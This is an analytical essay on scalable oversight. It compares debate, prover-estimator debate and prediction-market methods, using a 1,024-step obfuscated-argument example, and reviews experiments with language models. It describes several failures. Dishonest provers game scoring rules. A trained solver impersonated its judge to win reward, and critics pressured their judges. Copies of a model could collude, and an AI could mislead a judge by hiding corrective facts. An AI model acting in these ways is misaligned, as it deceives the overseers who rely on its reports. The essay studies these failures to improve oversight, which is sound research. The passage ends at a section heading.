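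Even with joint probabilities, the dishonest prover's average score of zero can consist of many small wins and a rare large loss. The prover can agree with the estimator until only one step is left, then claim that the estimator's probability of 1,023/1,024 for that step is too low. On average, the step is true in all but one of 1,024 debates, and each time the prover gains 1/1,024, twice the honest guarantee. In the remaining debate it loses nearly a full point. There is a 38% chance that a training run of 1,000 such debates never includes that loss, in which case training would reward the lie.

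### Selling the conclusion

A trader can sell shares in F itself without knowing the steps, but whether the trader profits depends on who settles the claim. Suppose F is the claim that a new bridge can carry a 40-tonne truck, and the 1,024 steps are the engineering calculation.

In the first case, a judge inspects some randomly chosen steps of the calculation and settles F as true if they all pass. The share then pays 1 unless the false step happens to be among those inspected:

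| Steps the judge inspects | Chance that F settles as true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.2% |
| 512 | 50.0% |
| 1,024 | 0% |

If the price is 0.50 and the judge will inspect ten steps, the trader expects to lose 0.49 on every share it sells. It does better by buying, even though it knows the bridge is unsafe, and traders like it will push the price up to 0.99. The price then accurately forecasts the judge's verdict on a false claim.

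In the second case, engineers settle the claim by driving a loaded truck onto a test span. F turns out to be false, and everyone who sold at 0.50 gains 0.50 per share. Traders who know that F is false will push its price toward 0 before the test, and nobody needs to find out which of the 1,024 steps was wrong. An ordinary recursive debate gives the honest side no comparable way to use the knowledge that F is false.

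However, the improvement comes from the test, which a developer could also use to reward debaters. A single forecaster rewarded by a proper scoring rule would have the same incentive as the trader to report that F is false. Trading does let several parties with different evidence contribute to one probability before the test result is known.

### The two kinds of market

The market in *AI safety via market making* belongs to the first case, because the judge's final opinion settles the claim. The result depends on how the judge treats an argument when nobody has shown a flaw in it. Suppose the judge thinks a sound argument and an argument with one false step are equally likely, and the record has room for ten steps. Adv doesn't know which step is false, so it can only pick ten at random. The judge's probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.2% if all ten pass, and drops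 to 0 if one fails.

M's best opening prediction for F is then 0.498, even if M is certain that F is false. For a true conclusion with 1,024 sound steps, it is 0.502. A judge who believes any argument without a demonstrated flaw would raise these predictions to 0.99 and 1, respectively. A judge who rejects every argument that nobody has checked in full would lower both to 0.

Adv could do better by explaining why it thinks F is false, but only if the judge can follow the reason.

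Letting Adv cite M's predictions can make things worse. In Hubinger's scheme for sums, the judge combines M's most likely answers to smaller questions. M assigns a probability of 99.9% to any single step being true, so its most likely answer is "true". The judge can combine two such answers into "both steps are true", then combine those into claims about four steps, and so on up to F. Every citation follows the rules, but the judge ends up certain of a false conclusion. Hubinger's proof avoids this by assuming that Adv can correct any wrong answer about a single step. Here, Adv could do so only by showing the judge up to 1,024 steps.

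In a logical-induction market, proofs settle the claims. If the deductive process eventually refutes F, the price of F goes to 0 in the limit, and a trader with an efficient way of recognising false conclusions can push it there sooner. The step prices only have to stay consistent with the price of F, even if traders can't identify the flaw from them. A trader can enforce this consistency by trading one share of every step against one share of F, since the total value of the step shares minus the value of the F share is 1,023 in every possible world.

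This link depends on how the market values unsettled shares. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a market paid out only on proofs, its prices would forecast whether sentences are provable. In such a market, a claim and its negation could both be worth nothing. Logical induction instead values shares in every world that is still open, so the prices of a claim and its negation add up to 1 in the limit even if neither is provable. Without this rule, a step that nobody could prove or refute would pay nothing, and the 1,024 steps would no longer add up to 1,023 plus F.

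If no efficient trader can tell false conclusions like F from true ones, a judge who needs an answer today may see the same price for both.

The table compares F with T, a true conclusion that rests on 1,024 true steps. In the row for prover-estimator debate, the estimator starts certain in both cases that the conclusion is false, and the prover disputes only the last probability.

| Method | F (one false step) | T (no false steps) |
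|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate | Its defender wins 99.9% of debates | Its defender wins every debate |
| Prover-estimator debate | The prover earns 0 on average | The prover earns 1/1,024 |
| Market making, ten steps checked | Opening price of 0.498 | Opening price of 0.502 |
| Logical-induction market | Price tends to 0, with no known deadline | Price tends to 1, with no known deadline |

### An honest argument of the same shape

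An overseer wants to reject F for safety and accept T for usefulness. Either is easy alone, but doing both with the same rule is hard.

Prover-estimator debate separates F from T on average, but the two provers in the table receive the same reward in 1,023 of every 1,024 debates. Li and colleagues' simpler protocol has a similar limit. Each split of the argument has ρ = 2, so if the agreed maximum is lower, the defenders of F and T both lose immediately. If the maximum is 2 or more, the second debater catches the lie about F in one of every 1,024 debates. Li and colleagues defend the lower maximum, arguing that people should distrust any argument that depends heavily on single pieces of evidence and also needs a fuzzy human judgement at every step.

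The judge's own inspections don't help much until they cover nearly everything. If T and F seem equally likely at first and k different steps all pass, the probability that the argument is sound becomes

1 / (2 − k/1,024).

| Steps that have passed | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50.2% |
| 100 | 52.6% |
| 512 | 66.7% |
| 911 | 90.1% |
| 1,014 | 99.0% |

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a possible way around this, which is to test whether the debaters would notice a flaw if there were one. The second debater creates a new problem, keeps the answer secret, and gives the problem to a fresh copy of the first debater. In the factoring example, it multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy wrongly says no, the second debater reveals the factor, which shows that the first debater makes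 confident claims about factors it cannot find.

The same test could support an honest argument. Suppose debaters find planted flaws with probability c, and real flaws are just as easy to find. If they find no flaw in a new argument, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to 1/(2 − c), as if the judge had inspected a share c of the steps. That probability is 99% if debaters find 99% of planted flaws, but stays at 50% if they never find any, as with factors of very large numbers. Traders could take the same test, and a fall in the price of a planted false step would count as finding it.

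The planted problems have to be as hard as the real ones and look the same to the copy. The post shows that this isn't always possible, because some cryptographic puzzles are as hard to construct with a known solution as they are to solve. A reader asked why the first debater couldn't answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against it only if the two problems were of similar difficulty, and that nobody knew how to make that assumption precise in a useful way. Still, the idea uses information that Li and colleagues' lower limit leaves out.

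### The marginal value mechanism

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making from yes-or-no forecasts to decisions of any kind. It starts from the problem that a judge can read a message and still misjudge its value, because other information would change its meaning.

In one example, the judge initially gives an event a 10% chance. A first message raises this to 40%, and a second, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. Suppose the judge rewards messages immediately, according to how much they seem to improve the forecast's expected logarithmic score. The first message alone would earn 0.31 and the two together only 0.04, so an AI that has both will hold back the second.

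Their marginal value mechanism delays the payment until the judge has read everything. Many copies of the same AI, all with the same information, take turns:

1. Each copy adds a message or stays silent.
2. After each message, the judge records the decision it would make at that point.
3. The exchange ends when the next copy expects to gain nothing by speaking.
4. The judge uses everything it has read to estimate how much each message improved the decision, and pays the copy that sent it accordingly.

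If x_n is the decision after message n and U(x) is the value of decision x, the copy that sent the message receives

R_n = E[U(x_n) − U(x_(n−1)) | all messages] − cost of message n.

In the forecasting example, if messages are free, the first copy now loses 0.05 for pushing the forecast from 10% to 40%, and the second gains 0.09 for bringing it down to 20%. The payments for forecasts under the logarithmic rule match Hanson's market scoring rule, except that the judge's final probability replaces a definite outcome. Hubinger's Adv earns a reward for any large move in the price, whereas here a copy loses money on a misleading move if a later message exposes it.

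Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn against fixing the number of copies in advance. The payments don't add up to zero, so a fixed group could collude to collect as much as possible from the judge. Collusion is harder when a newcomer could join and profit by exposing the group.

Their main theorem describes the equilibrium, in which every copy makes its best move at every possible point in the exchange. It relies on two definitions. A message extends the exchange if the judge, having just read it, considers it worth at least its cost. An opening message is inextensible if nobody can extend it, or if every extension has a reply that leaves the exchange inextensible again. At equilibrium:

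- The first copy sends an inextensible message.
- Among all inextensible messages, it chooses the one that the judge values most on first reading.
- All later copies stay silent.

This resembles the original hope for debate, that the first speaker would choose an argument that can survive every objection. The judge would never have to read the objections, because the threat of them would shape the opening argument. But the argument that best survives objections is not always the one that would help the judge most.

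### When the right answer costs too much to defend

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with a choice between two options, 0 and 1. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong choice is worth 0. The AI's full information favours option 1, but the judge starts out preferring option 0. Three messages are available:

| Message | What the judge prefers after reading it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| I₁, evidence for option 1 | Option 1 | Low |
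| I₂, a refutation of I₁ | Option 0 | Low |
| I₃, a refutation of I₂ | Option 1 | 100 |

The best plan is to send only I₁. But if the first copy sends it, the second can send I₂ and gain nearly 1 for apparently correcting the judge. A third copy could restore the right answer with I₃, but it would lose 100 to gain 1. I₂ therefore goes unanswered, and the judge concludes that I₁ made the decision worse. The first copy foresees this and stays silent, so the judge chooses option 0.

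If the right choice were worth more than 100, a third copy would pay for the defence, and the threat of I₃ would deter the second copy from objecting. This suggests that the mechanism's losses can't exceed the cost of defending the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a general limit like this and propose using it to compare oversight methods, but they have not yet found the right expression for the cost.

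Obfuscated arguments create the same problem. In the case of T, the argument corresponds to I₁, and the objection that one of its 1,024 steps must be false corresponds to I₂. The objection takes one sentence to state, but a complete answer, I₃, has to show that every step is true, which takes 1,024 checks. If the judge takes the bare objection seriously and values the right decision less than the effort of those checks, no copy will defend T.

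The judge could ignore objections that don't identify a false step. Whoever opposes F must then find the bad step, which takes about 512 checks on average, and will stay silent if the right decision is worth less than that effort. So the judge's rule for unsupported objections determines whether the mechanism loses a true conclusion or accepts a false one.

More stable arguments take far fewer checks to defend. With three levels and ρ = 2, the lower limit from Li and colleagues is on the order of eight checks, compared with about 820 for the 1,024-step argument.

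## Experiments with language models

The calculations for the 1,024-step argument assumed that every player finds its best move. Experiments can show whether language models do, but so far researchers have tested debate far more thoroughly than trading. In a 2026 study, training a model against a critic made it harder for the model to fool a weak judge on maths problems. The main experiment on market making involved no training, and in the first attempt to train a prover and an estimator, they learned almost nothing. None of these studies used arguments whose flaws are truly hard to find.

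### Market making with prompted models

Gho and colleagues went beyond Holmes's 2024 toy version by measuring how market making affects accuracy. A single model plays both the market maker and the trader, under different prompts. The market maker gives its reasoning with each probability, and each of the trader's arguments is one sentence long. In one sample prompt, the market maker is certain that cleaning dishes with dishwashing liquid is morally acceptable, and the trader has to support or attack this view. The exchange ends after ten judgements, or sooner if the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another.

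Gho and colleagues compared the market maker's last answer with its first on five sets of questions with known answers. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, Scruples covers everyday dilemmas, CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers general knowledge, and two parts of a test called ETHICS cover moral common sense and justice. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
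|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.08 | 6.05 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 9.99 |
| GPT | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.77 | −1.00 |
| Llama | 5.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −0.86 |

Results for individual models varied widely around these averages. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 11 to 18 points on every test, while the smallest Qwen model hardly changed. The larger of the two open GPT models lost accuracy on four of the five tests. Gho and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models benefit most, because they can follow the arguments but are still uncertain enough to change their answers.

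The paper also reports that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. This is hard to assess because the paper gives no accuracy figures for debate and doesn't describe how the debates were run. According to its conclusion, debate sometimes improved more over its own starting point than market making did.

The experiment leaves out most of what Hubinger's argument depends on. No human or separate model acts as the judge, so the market maker reports its own opinion instead of predicting someone else's. Without training, neither role adapts to the other, and the stopping rule doesn't identify an equilibrium. The rule would count probabilities of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.45 as settled even though the answer changed twice. The trader's prompt also prohibits making anything up, which excludes the misleading arguments that worried Shah.

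Extra reasoning alone might explain the gains. The final answer comes after several more rounds of writing than the first, and Gho and colleagues link Qwen's results to its training in step-by-step reasoning. A fair comparison would let the same model reconsider its answer alone for as many rounds. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tried something close to this with Llama 3.1 8B. Three rounds of reviewing its own answers lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 76.4% to 67.2%, so more rounds don't always help. But this model hadn't gained anything on TruthfulQA from market making either, so it is still unclear whether extra reasoning explains the Qwen models' gains.

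### Markets with several traders

A market should be most useful when its traders know different things, but Begin and colleagues tested one whose traders were all copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each copy started with $100 and traded on TruthfulQA questions through Hanson's automatic market maker. It named an answer and a confidence level, and a fixed rule bought shares if the confidence was higher than the price. Markets of 5 to 40 honest copies favoured the right answer on 66.0% to 69.6% of questions, while a single copy scored 70.2%.

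The copies added so little because they tended to make the same mistakes. If N forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. The measured correlation was 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. No number of copies can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. Across different model families the correlation fell to 0.40, making ten traders worth about 2.2. Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers that people or other models rate highly. In one family of models, this step alone raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. So when ten copies of a model all trust an obfuscated argument, their agreement is only slightly better evidence than one copy's opinion.

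Begin and colleagues also told some agents to push for wrong answers, and compared the market with a form of debate in which agents read one another's arguments and revise their answers. With one malicious agent among ten, debate scored 74.0% and the market 67.6%. With nine malicious agents, debate fell to 44.0% and the market to 59.6%. The market's score fell less, but it ended only 9.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing. This form of debate has no judge who rewards the winner, so the comparison is weak evidence about debate as an oversight method.

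The market was much more accurate when the malicious traders followed a rule not to bet against a strong consensus. With nine malicious traders, the rule raised accuracy from 58.4% to 75.2%. But the researchers supplied that rule, and a malicious trader who cared more about the final price than about losing money would have no reason to follow it.

Traders with different information also have to learn from one another's trades. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three models private clues that together determined whether a share would pay 1 or 0. In theory, rational traders in these markets should always end up at the right price. Across 1,772 markets, the median price of the winning share was almost 1 in the two easier kinds of puzzle and 0.73 in a harder kind. In the hardest kind it was 0.50, no better than chance. The hardest puzzle resembles one in which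 people see whether everyone else's face is dirty and must work out from the others' behaviour whether their own is.

Galanis ran 576 more markets in April 2026 with three of the strongest models then available. These models did better on the three easier puzzles but not on the hardest. On that puzzle, fewer markets were confidently wrong, and more had prices that stayed near 0.50.

Telling the traders to plan ahead, or to think only about the current trade, made no difference to the price. But the models hardly seemed able to plan, so this doesn't show that myopia, which Hubinger requires of both models, is unimportant. Their public messages became more honest in rounds 3 and 6, as if the market were about to close, even when it had nine rounds. A trader trained to plan across rounds might behave very differently.

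Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, trained models to decide how much to bet. Each model submits one forecast and one wager w. After the outcome is known, it receives

w · (s − b − c·w),

where s is its score under a proper scoring rule, b is a benchmark calculated from the other models' reports, and c is a positive constant. A model that expects to beat the benchmark by an amount a does best to wager a/(2c). With c = 0.5, for example, the best wager equals the expected advantage. A model that expects to do worse than the others should bet nothing.

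The wagers then serve as weights for combining the forecasts. On four sets of exam-style questions and one set of forecasting questions, Luo and colleagues' method performed as well as methods that need central access to every model's private information. Models can therefore learn when they know more than the others, at least if someone reveals the correct answers during training.

All of these markets settle on known outcomes. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market that could settle on the evidence traders submit, with a language model as judge. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a server for a market in which language models inspect information for a buyer before deciding whether to pay for it. There seems to be no published trial in which language models trade on claims that nobody can check.

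### Training a prover and an estimator

At least one experiment, reported in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), has trained models using prover-estimator debate. It used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages that often run to several thousand words. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The main claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct. Two larger commercial models acted as the judge, checking each final subclaim several times and taking a majority vote.

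Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator was updated in every round and the prover in every fifth, which fits Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update the estimator more often. Neither improved much:

- The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no upward trend.
- The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes.
- The prover's behaviour hardly moved away from that of the original model.

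Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to train for 120 rounds, and the prover's reward stayed near zero.

Guan and Hou write that the models converged to degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. But their figures suggest that the prover barely changed from its starting point and so hadn't learned to exploit the estimator. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim doesn't properly represent the main claim, and the next has no direct connection to the first. The estimator gives a probability close to 50% each time, even though it has access to the passage.

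The training rewards also differ from the protocol's payments, which need a judge only for the claim at the bottom. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the Brier score using correct answers for the subclaims, which oversight is supposed to do without. The prover's reward also came from the correct answers, and favoured both subclaims that the estimator got wrong and debates that led to the right conclusion. Even if training had succeeded, it would not have shown that the protocol's own payments make a prover honest.

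An experiment with a billion-parameter model can show that the software works and where learning first fails. Here, the first failure was in dividing a claim into relevant parts, which is the prover's job. A model that can't do this can't build either a stable argument or a convincing obfuscated one, so the result is little evidence of how strong models would behave. Guan and Hou acknowledge the small scale but also call the failure structural. They propose training the estimator alone first, then letting the prover learn against it.

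### A benchmark for oversight methods

These studies measure success differently, which makes it hard to compare trading with debate. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) proposed a common measure in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They argue against measuring the judge's accuracy, because a judge who believes everything would look very accurate as long as the AI is usually honest. In a quick check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge's accuracy would not show what happens when an AI lies.

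Their measure is the agent score difference. They run each question twice, once with an AI arguing for the right answer and once with it arguing for the wrong one. If p is the judge's probability for the right answer in the first run and q is its probability for the wrong answer in the second, the logarithmic version is

ln p − ln q.

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the AI scores 0.29 more for telling the truth. The experiments used a Brier version, which simplifies to 2(p − q) and has a maximum of 2.

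Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested four types of oversight on 100 grade-school maths problems. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the agents were stronger models, some with calculators.

| Method | What the judge hears | Score difference | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | An argument for each answer | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Naive judge | Nothing | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Propaganda | An argument for one answer | 1.23 | 0.61 |
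| Consultancy | One side, which the judge can question | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

The judge did best with debate, but only modestly better than a judge who heard nothing. It did worst when it could question a single AI, apparently because the conversation gave the AI more opportunities to mislead the judge. Adding debate rounds made no significant difference, perhaps because the problems were so easy.

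The study cites market making as another oversight proposal but doesn't test it. The measure could easily be applied to market making and to the 1,024-step argument. For that argument, the score difference would be only about 0.01 with the judge who checks ten random steps. A benchmark with only easy problems would not reveal this failure.

The dishonest agents are also simulated, by prompting a model to defend an assigned answer, and training could produce better liars. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work examine the worst cases as well as the average, because a single successful deception might do serious harm.

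### Training against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the models learn how to persuade the judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, a solver writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which argues against the solution before the judge decides. The solver's reward is the share of eight judge votes that it wins, and the critic receives the rest.

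Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's decisions remained informative for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak:

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
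| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than the stable accuracy, because on a task without known answers nobody would know when to stop training.

The critic also fooled the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room for careful explanation. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that it must reject the solution. They tolerate some of this because they keep only the solver's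 first answer after training, much as Hubinger would discard Adv. But they worry that the word limit may also suppress important objections.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which another team trained a Qwen model on easier maths problems. Here too, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Answers can therefore improve even as the judge gets worse, though this may not last.

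One side experiment comes close to the case of a debater who knows that F is false but can't show why. Kenton and colleagues trained critics on fixed solutions, using the correct answers for the rewards. One critic only had to say whether each solution was right, and it learned to do so well. Another had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, and it learned slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too stubborn or inconsistent. The first critic is like a trader whose bets settle on the truth, and the second is like one whose bets settle on the judge's opinion. The experiment shows that knowing the answer and persuading a judge are separate skills, but it doesn't test obfuscation, since the critics may well have been able to find the errors.

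It is unclear how much training the critic needs. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On 28 questions in programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, adding a critic often prevented the solver from fooling the judge, but selecting stronger critiques had no measurable further benefit. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, got results similar to or worse than the baseline with a fixed critic, and concluded that the two roles must train together. The results may differ because the solvers were optimised by different amounts. A solver that trains on thousands of problems can learn a fixed critic's habits, while picking the best of ten or twenty solutions to one problem gives much less opportunity to exploit them.

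To check whether extra reasoning could explain the benefit, Arcadia Alignment also gave solvers without a critic as much additional thinking as the longest debates used. Debate still did better on programming and visual puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal proofs. A test of market making would need the same control.

A debate also depends on the judge's ability to tell good criticism from bad. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied untrained models on code, logic and maths, with critics that were free to agree with the solution. Debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and subjects, mainly when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. But the judge often followed the critic. In one pair of models, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it recognised) was 0.88 when the critic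 was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues caution that the critic's mistakes may be concentrated on harder questions. Still, a judge that relies this heavily on the critic offers little protection against flaws the critic can't find.

### A test with flaws that are hard to find

Guan and Hou state that they built no benchmark with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. The other studies didn't set out to test obfuscation either. In maths and programming, a critic can often expose a wrong answer by re-solving the problem or finding an input on which the program fails. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular errors, and its questions don't involve long arguments.

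A direct test needs conclusions that the AI systems can recognise as false without being able to find the false step in the argument. The RSA-2048 example suggests a way to produce them. A researcher multiplies two secret primes to get a 2,048-bit number, and a dishonest debater claims that this number is prime. The debater divides the range of possible values for the smaller factor into 1,024 intervals, each equally likely to contain it, and asserts of each one that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false. For comparison, the researcher also uses primes of the same size, for which all 1,024 assertions are true.

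The judge would be a weaker model that can't run a primality test but may ask the researcher about a few intervals. Only some runs should let the honest debater explain why the test is reliable.

A second set of arguments should be in ordinary language. Engineers could write long safety calculations, each in a sound version and a version with one planted error. The researchers would keep only the calculations where experts and strong models fail to find the error within a fixed time but can tell from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong. They would need to repeat this screening whenever better models appear.

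Recursive debate, prover-estimator debate and market making should then train on the same arguments, with the same judge and the same amount of computation. The comparison also needs a single forecaster trained with a proper scoring rule. If it does as well as a group of traders, the benefit comes from scoring probabilities, not from trading. Each method should run once with the judge's opinion as the settlement and once with the researcher's answer, because the 1,024-step calculations suggest that the settlement matters more than the choice between debate and trading.

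The main results would be each method's separate rates of accepting sound arguments and false ones, since overall accuracy alone could hide a judge who accepts everything. The experiments should also vary the length of the arguments, for example from 16 steps to 1,024. A critic that picks a step at random would expose about 62 of 1,000 false arguments at the shortest length, but only about one at the longest. If trained critics follow the same pattern, obfuscation is an obstacle for them. If their success hardly falls with length, they can find flaws in some way the theory leaves out.

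## How prices and judges can be manipulated

The traders in the experiments with language models hardly planned ahead. More capable traders could profit by misleading one another or the judge who settles the claim, or by changing the event that the claim describes. In theory, traders withhold information that is worth more in combination with what others know, such as checks on the steps of an obfuscated argument. Most of the proposed defences rely on a later trader who profits by correcting an earlier one, and these defences may fail when all the traders are copies of one model. In a field experiment with human traders, small manipulations still affected prices after two months.

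### Traders who wait or bluff

Under Hanson's market maker, a trader who acts only once does best by moving the price to match their own belief. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, studied traders who can trade more than once. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and trade on the claim that both coins landed heads. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again.

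With fair coins, the price opens at 0.25. If Alice has tails, she knows the claim is false and can sell until the price reaches 0, which earns her ln(1/0.75), or 0.29, if the market maker's constant b is 1. She can instead pretend to have heads by raising the price to 0.50. This loses her 0.41, but if Bob has heads, he will raise the price further, and she can then sell from a higher price. If Bob believed her completely, he would raise the price to 1, and her profit under the logarithmic rule would have no limit.

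Bob therefore can't assume that her first trade is honest. Chen and colleagues worked out the equilibrium when these are Alice's only two opening strategies. With fair coins, Alice bluffs a third of the time when she has tails, and Bob raises the price only to 0.75 when he has heads. After a bluff, Alice's last trade earns 0.69 on average, which leaves 0.29 after subtracting her initial loss, the same as for honest trading. In one market out of twelve, the price is 0.75 just before Alice's last trade even though the claim is false.

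The same problem arises in markets that don't involve coins. Chen and colleagues proved that if the traders' private information is independent and at least one of them trades more than once, honest trading from the start is not an equilibrium, except in some degenerate cases. If the market has no fixed end, no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades.

They also found a large class of markets where traders gain nothing by bluffing. Suppose a factory has used either good or bad materials, and customers trade on which it was. A product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials are good and a 10% chance if they are bad. Each customer knows only whether their own product broke. These observations are independent once we know the quality of the materials. In markets with this property, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly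 at the first opportunity.

### Substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, explain the difference by asking how much one piece of information adds to another. Let V(A) be the expected score of a forecaster who knows A. The value that B adds to A is then

V(A and B) − V(A).

Two pieces of information are substitutes if each adds less when the other is already known, and complements if each adds more. For somebody deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither is much help in predicting rain by itself, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

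In the factory example, if the probability of bad materials starts at 50%, one broken product raises it to 91%. A second raises it only to 99%, so the customers' observations are substitutes.

When Alice trades both before and after Bob, the final price reflects everything they know, so their combined profit is fixed and Alice earns whatever Bob does not. Bob's profit is the value his information adds to what Alice has already revealed. If their information is substitutable, she should reveal hers immediately to make his less valuable. If it is complementary, revealing hers would make his more valuable, so she should wait until he has traded. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives a short proof of this three-trade case for the logarithmic rule.

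Chen and Waggoner extended the result to any number of traders and any trading order. The extension requires a strict form of each definition, which also covers traders who reveal only part of what they know. In every equilibrium, traders rush to reveal their information if it consists of substitutes, and all delay as long as possible if it consists of complements. Chen and Waggoner also looked for scoring rules that would turn any given information into substitutes, and found that in general no such rule exists.

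Much real information falls between the two. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) notes that analyzing these cases may require new mathematical methods if even a fourth trade is added to the Alice–Bob–Alice market.

### The steps of an obfuscated argument

Checks on the individual steps of a long argument are complements. Suppose an argument of 1,024 steps is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one false step. Alice has checked the first 512 steps and Bob the other 512, and they trade on whether the argument is sound. Under the logarithmic rule, Bob's check is worth 0.22 by itself and 0.48 if Alice's result is already public, because the two checks together determine whether the argument is sound.

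Alice therefore does best to keep quiet until Bob has traded. The incentive to wait is stronger when many traders each know one step. If 1,024 traders reveal their checks in turn, the last check is worth, on average, about eleven times as much as the first.

Pieces of evidence about the conclusion can instead be substitutes. For example, several engineers may doubt that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne truck because each has seen a similar bridge fail. Their observations are substitutes, as in the factory example, if they are independent once we know whether the bridge is strong enough. A market should therefore collect general doubts about F quickly and checks of its steps slowly.

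Waiting does little harm if everybody knows when the market will close. Each trader still has a reason to be honest in its final trade, so the closing price contains all the information. However, an overseer who acts on an earlier price may see almost none of that information.

To discourage waiting and bluffing, Chen and colleagues proposed a market maker that shrinks the profit or loss from later trades. It multiplies the result of trade number i by δ^(i−1), where δ is between 0 and 1. They proved that, with two traders who have independent information, the price then approaches the correct one exponentially fast, even if some bluffing continues. In the coin example, Alice's rate of bluffing falls from 33% to 22% when δ is 0.9, and to 0.4% when δ is 0.5.

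But the same discount applies to honest corrections. With δ = 0.5, the tenth trade pays only 1/512 of the normal amount, so a trader who discovers a serious mistake late has little reason to report it.

Hubinger requires both models to be myopic. In Hanson's kind of market, myopia would remove the motive for waiting and bluffing, since a trader that ignores later trades does best by being honest now. But market making rewards moves differently. In Hanson's market, a trader who moves the price from 0.30 to 0.80 and back again earns nothing in total because the two payments cancel, whereas Hubinger's Adv earns 0.50 for each move.

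### Hiding the correction

An AI can mislead a judge without saying anything false. In the forecasting example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, one fact raises the judge's forecast from 0.1 to 0.4 and a second lowers it to 0.2, so an AI that is rewarded immediately hides the second fact.

In their full example, once the judge knows the first fact, the second piece of information has a two-thirds chance of being favourable, which would raise the forecast to 0.5. It has a one-third chance of being unfavourable, which would lower the forecast to 0.2.

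This suggests a defence. An AI with a favourable second fact would show it, because the two facts together would earn 0.51, compared with 0.31 for the first alone. So a judge who knows that the AI has a second fact can treat its silence as bad news and move straight to 0.2, and the AI then gains nothing by hiding that fact.

The defence fails if the judge doesn't know that anything is missing, which is likely when the AI knows far more than the judge. Cross-examination might help, because a later trader could ask a saved copy of the AI what it had left out. The copy could lie, so someone would also need to be able to detect the lie.

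Myopia doesn't prevent this kind of omission. In market making, suppose M's predictions follow the judge's forecasts. Adv earns 0.30 for showing the first fact and 0.10 for showing both, so a myopic Adv starts by showing only the first, which is misleading on its own. At the next step it can earn another 0.20 by adding the second fact. The judge then ends up at 0.2, and M can learn to predict this from the start, but if the record has room for only one message, the judge stays at 0.4.

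Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's marginal value mechanism, which rewards messages only after the judge has read everything, also relies on somebody adding the second fact. If nobody does, the first message still receives a reward of 0.31.

### A judge who stops reading

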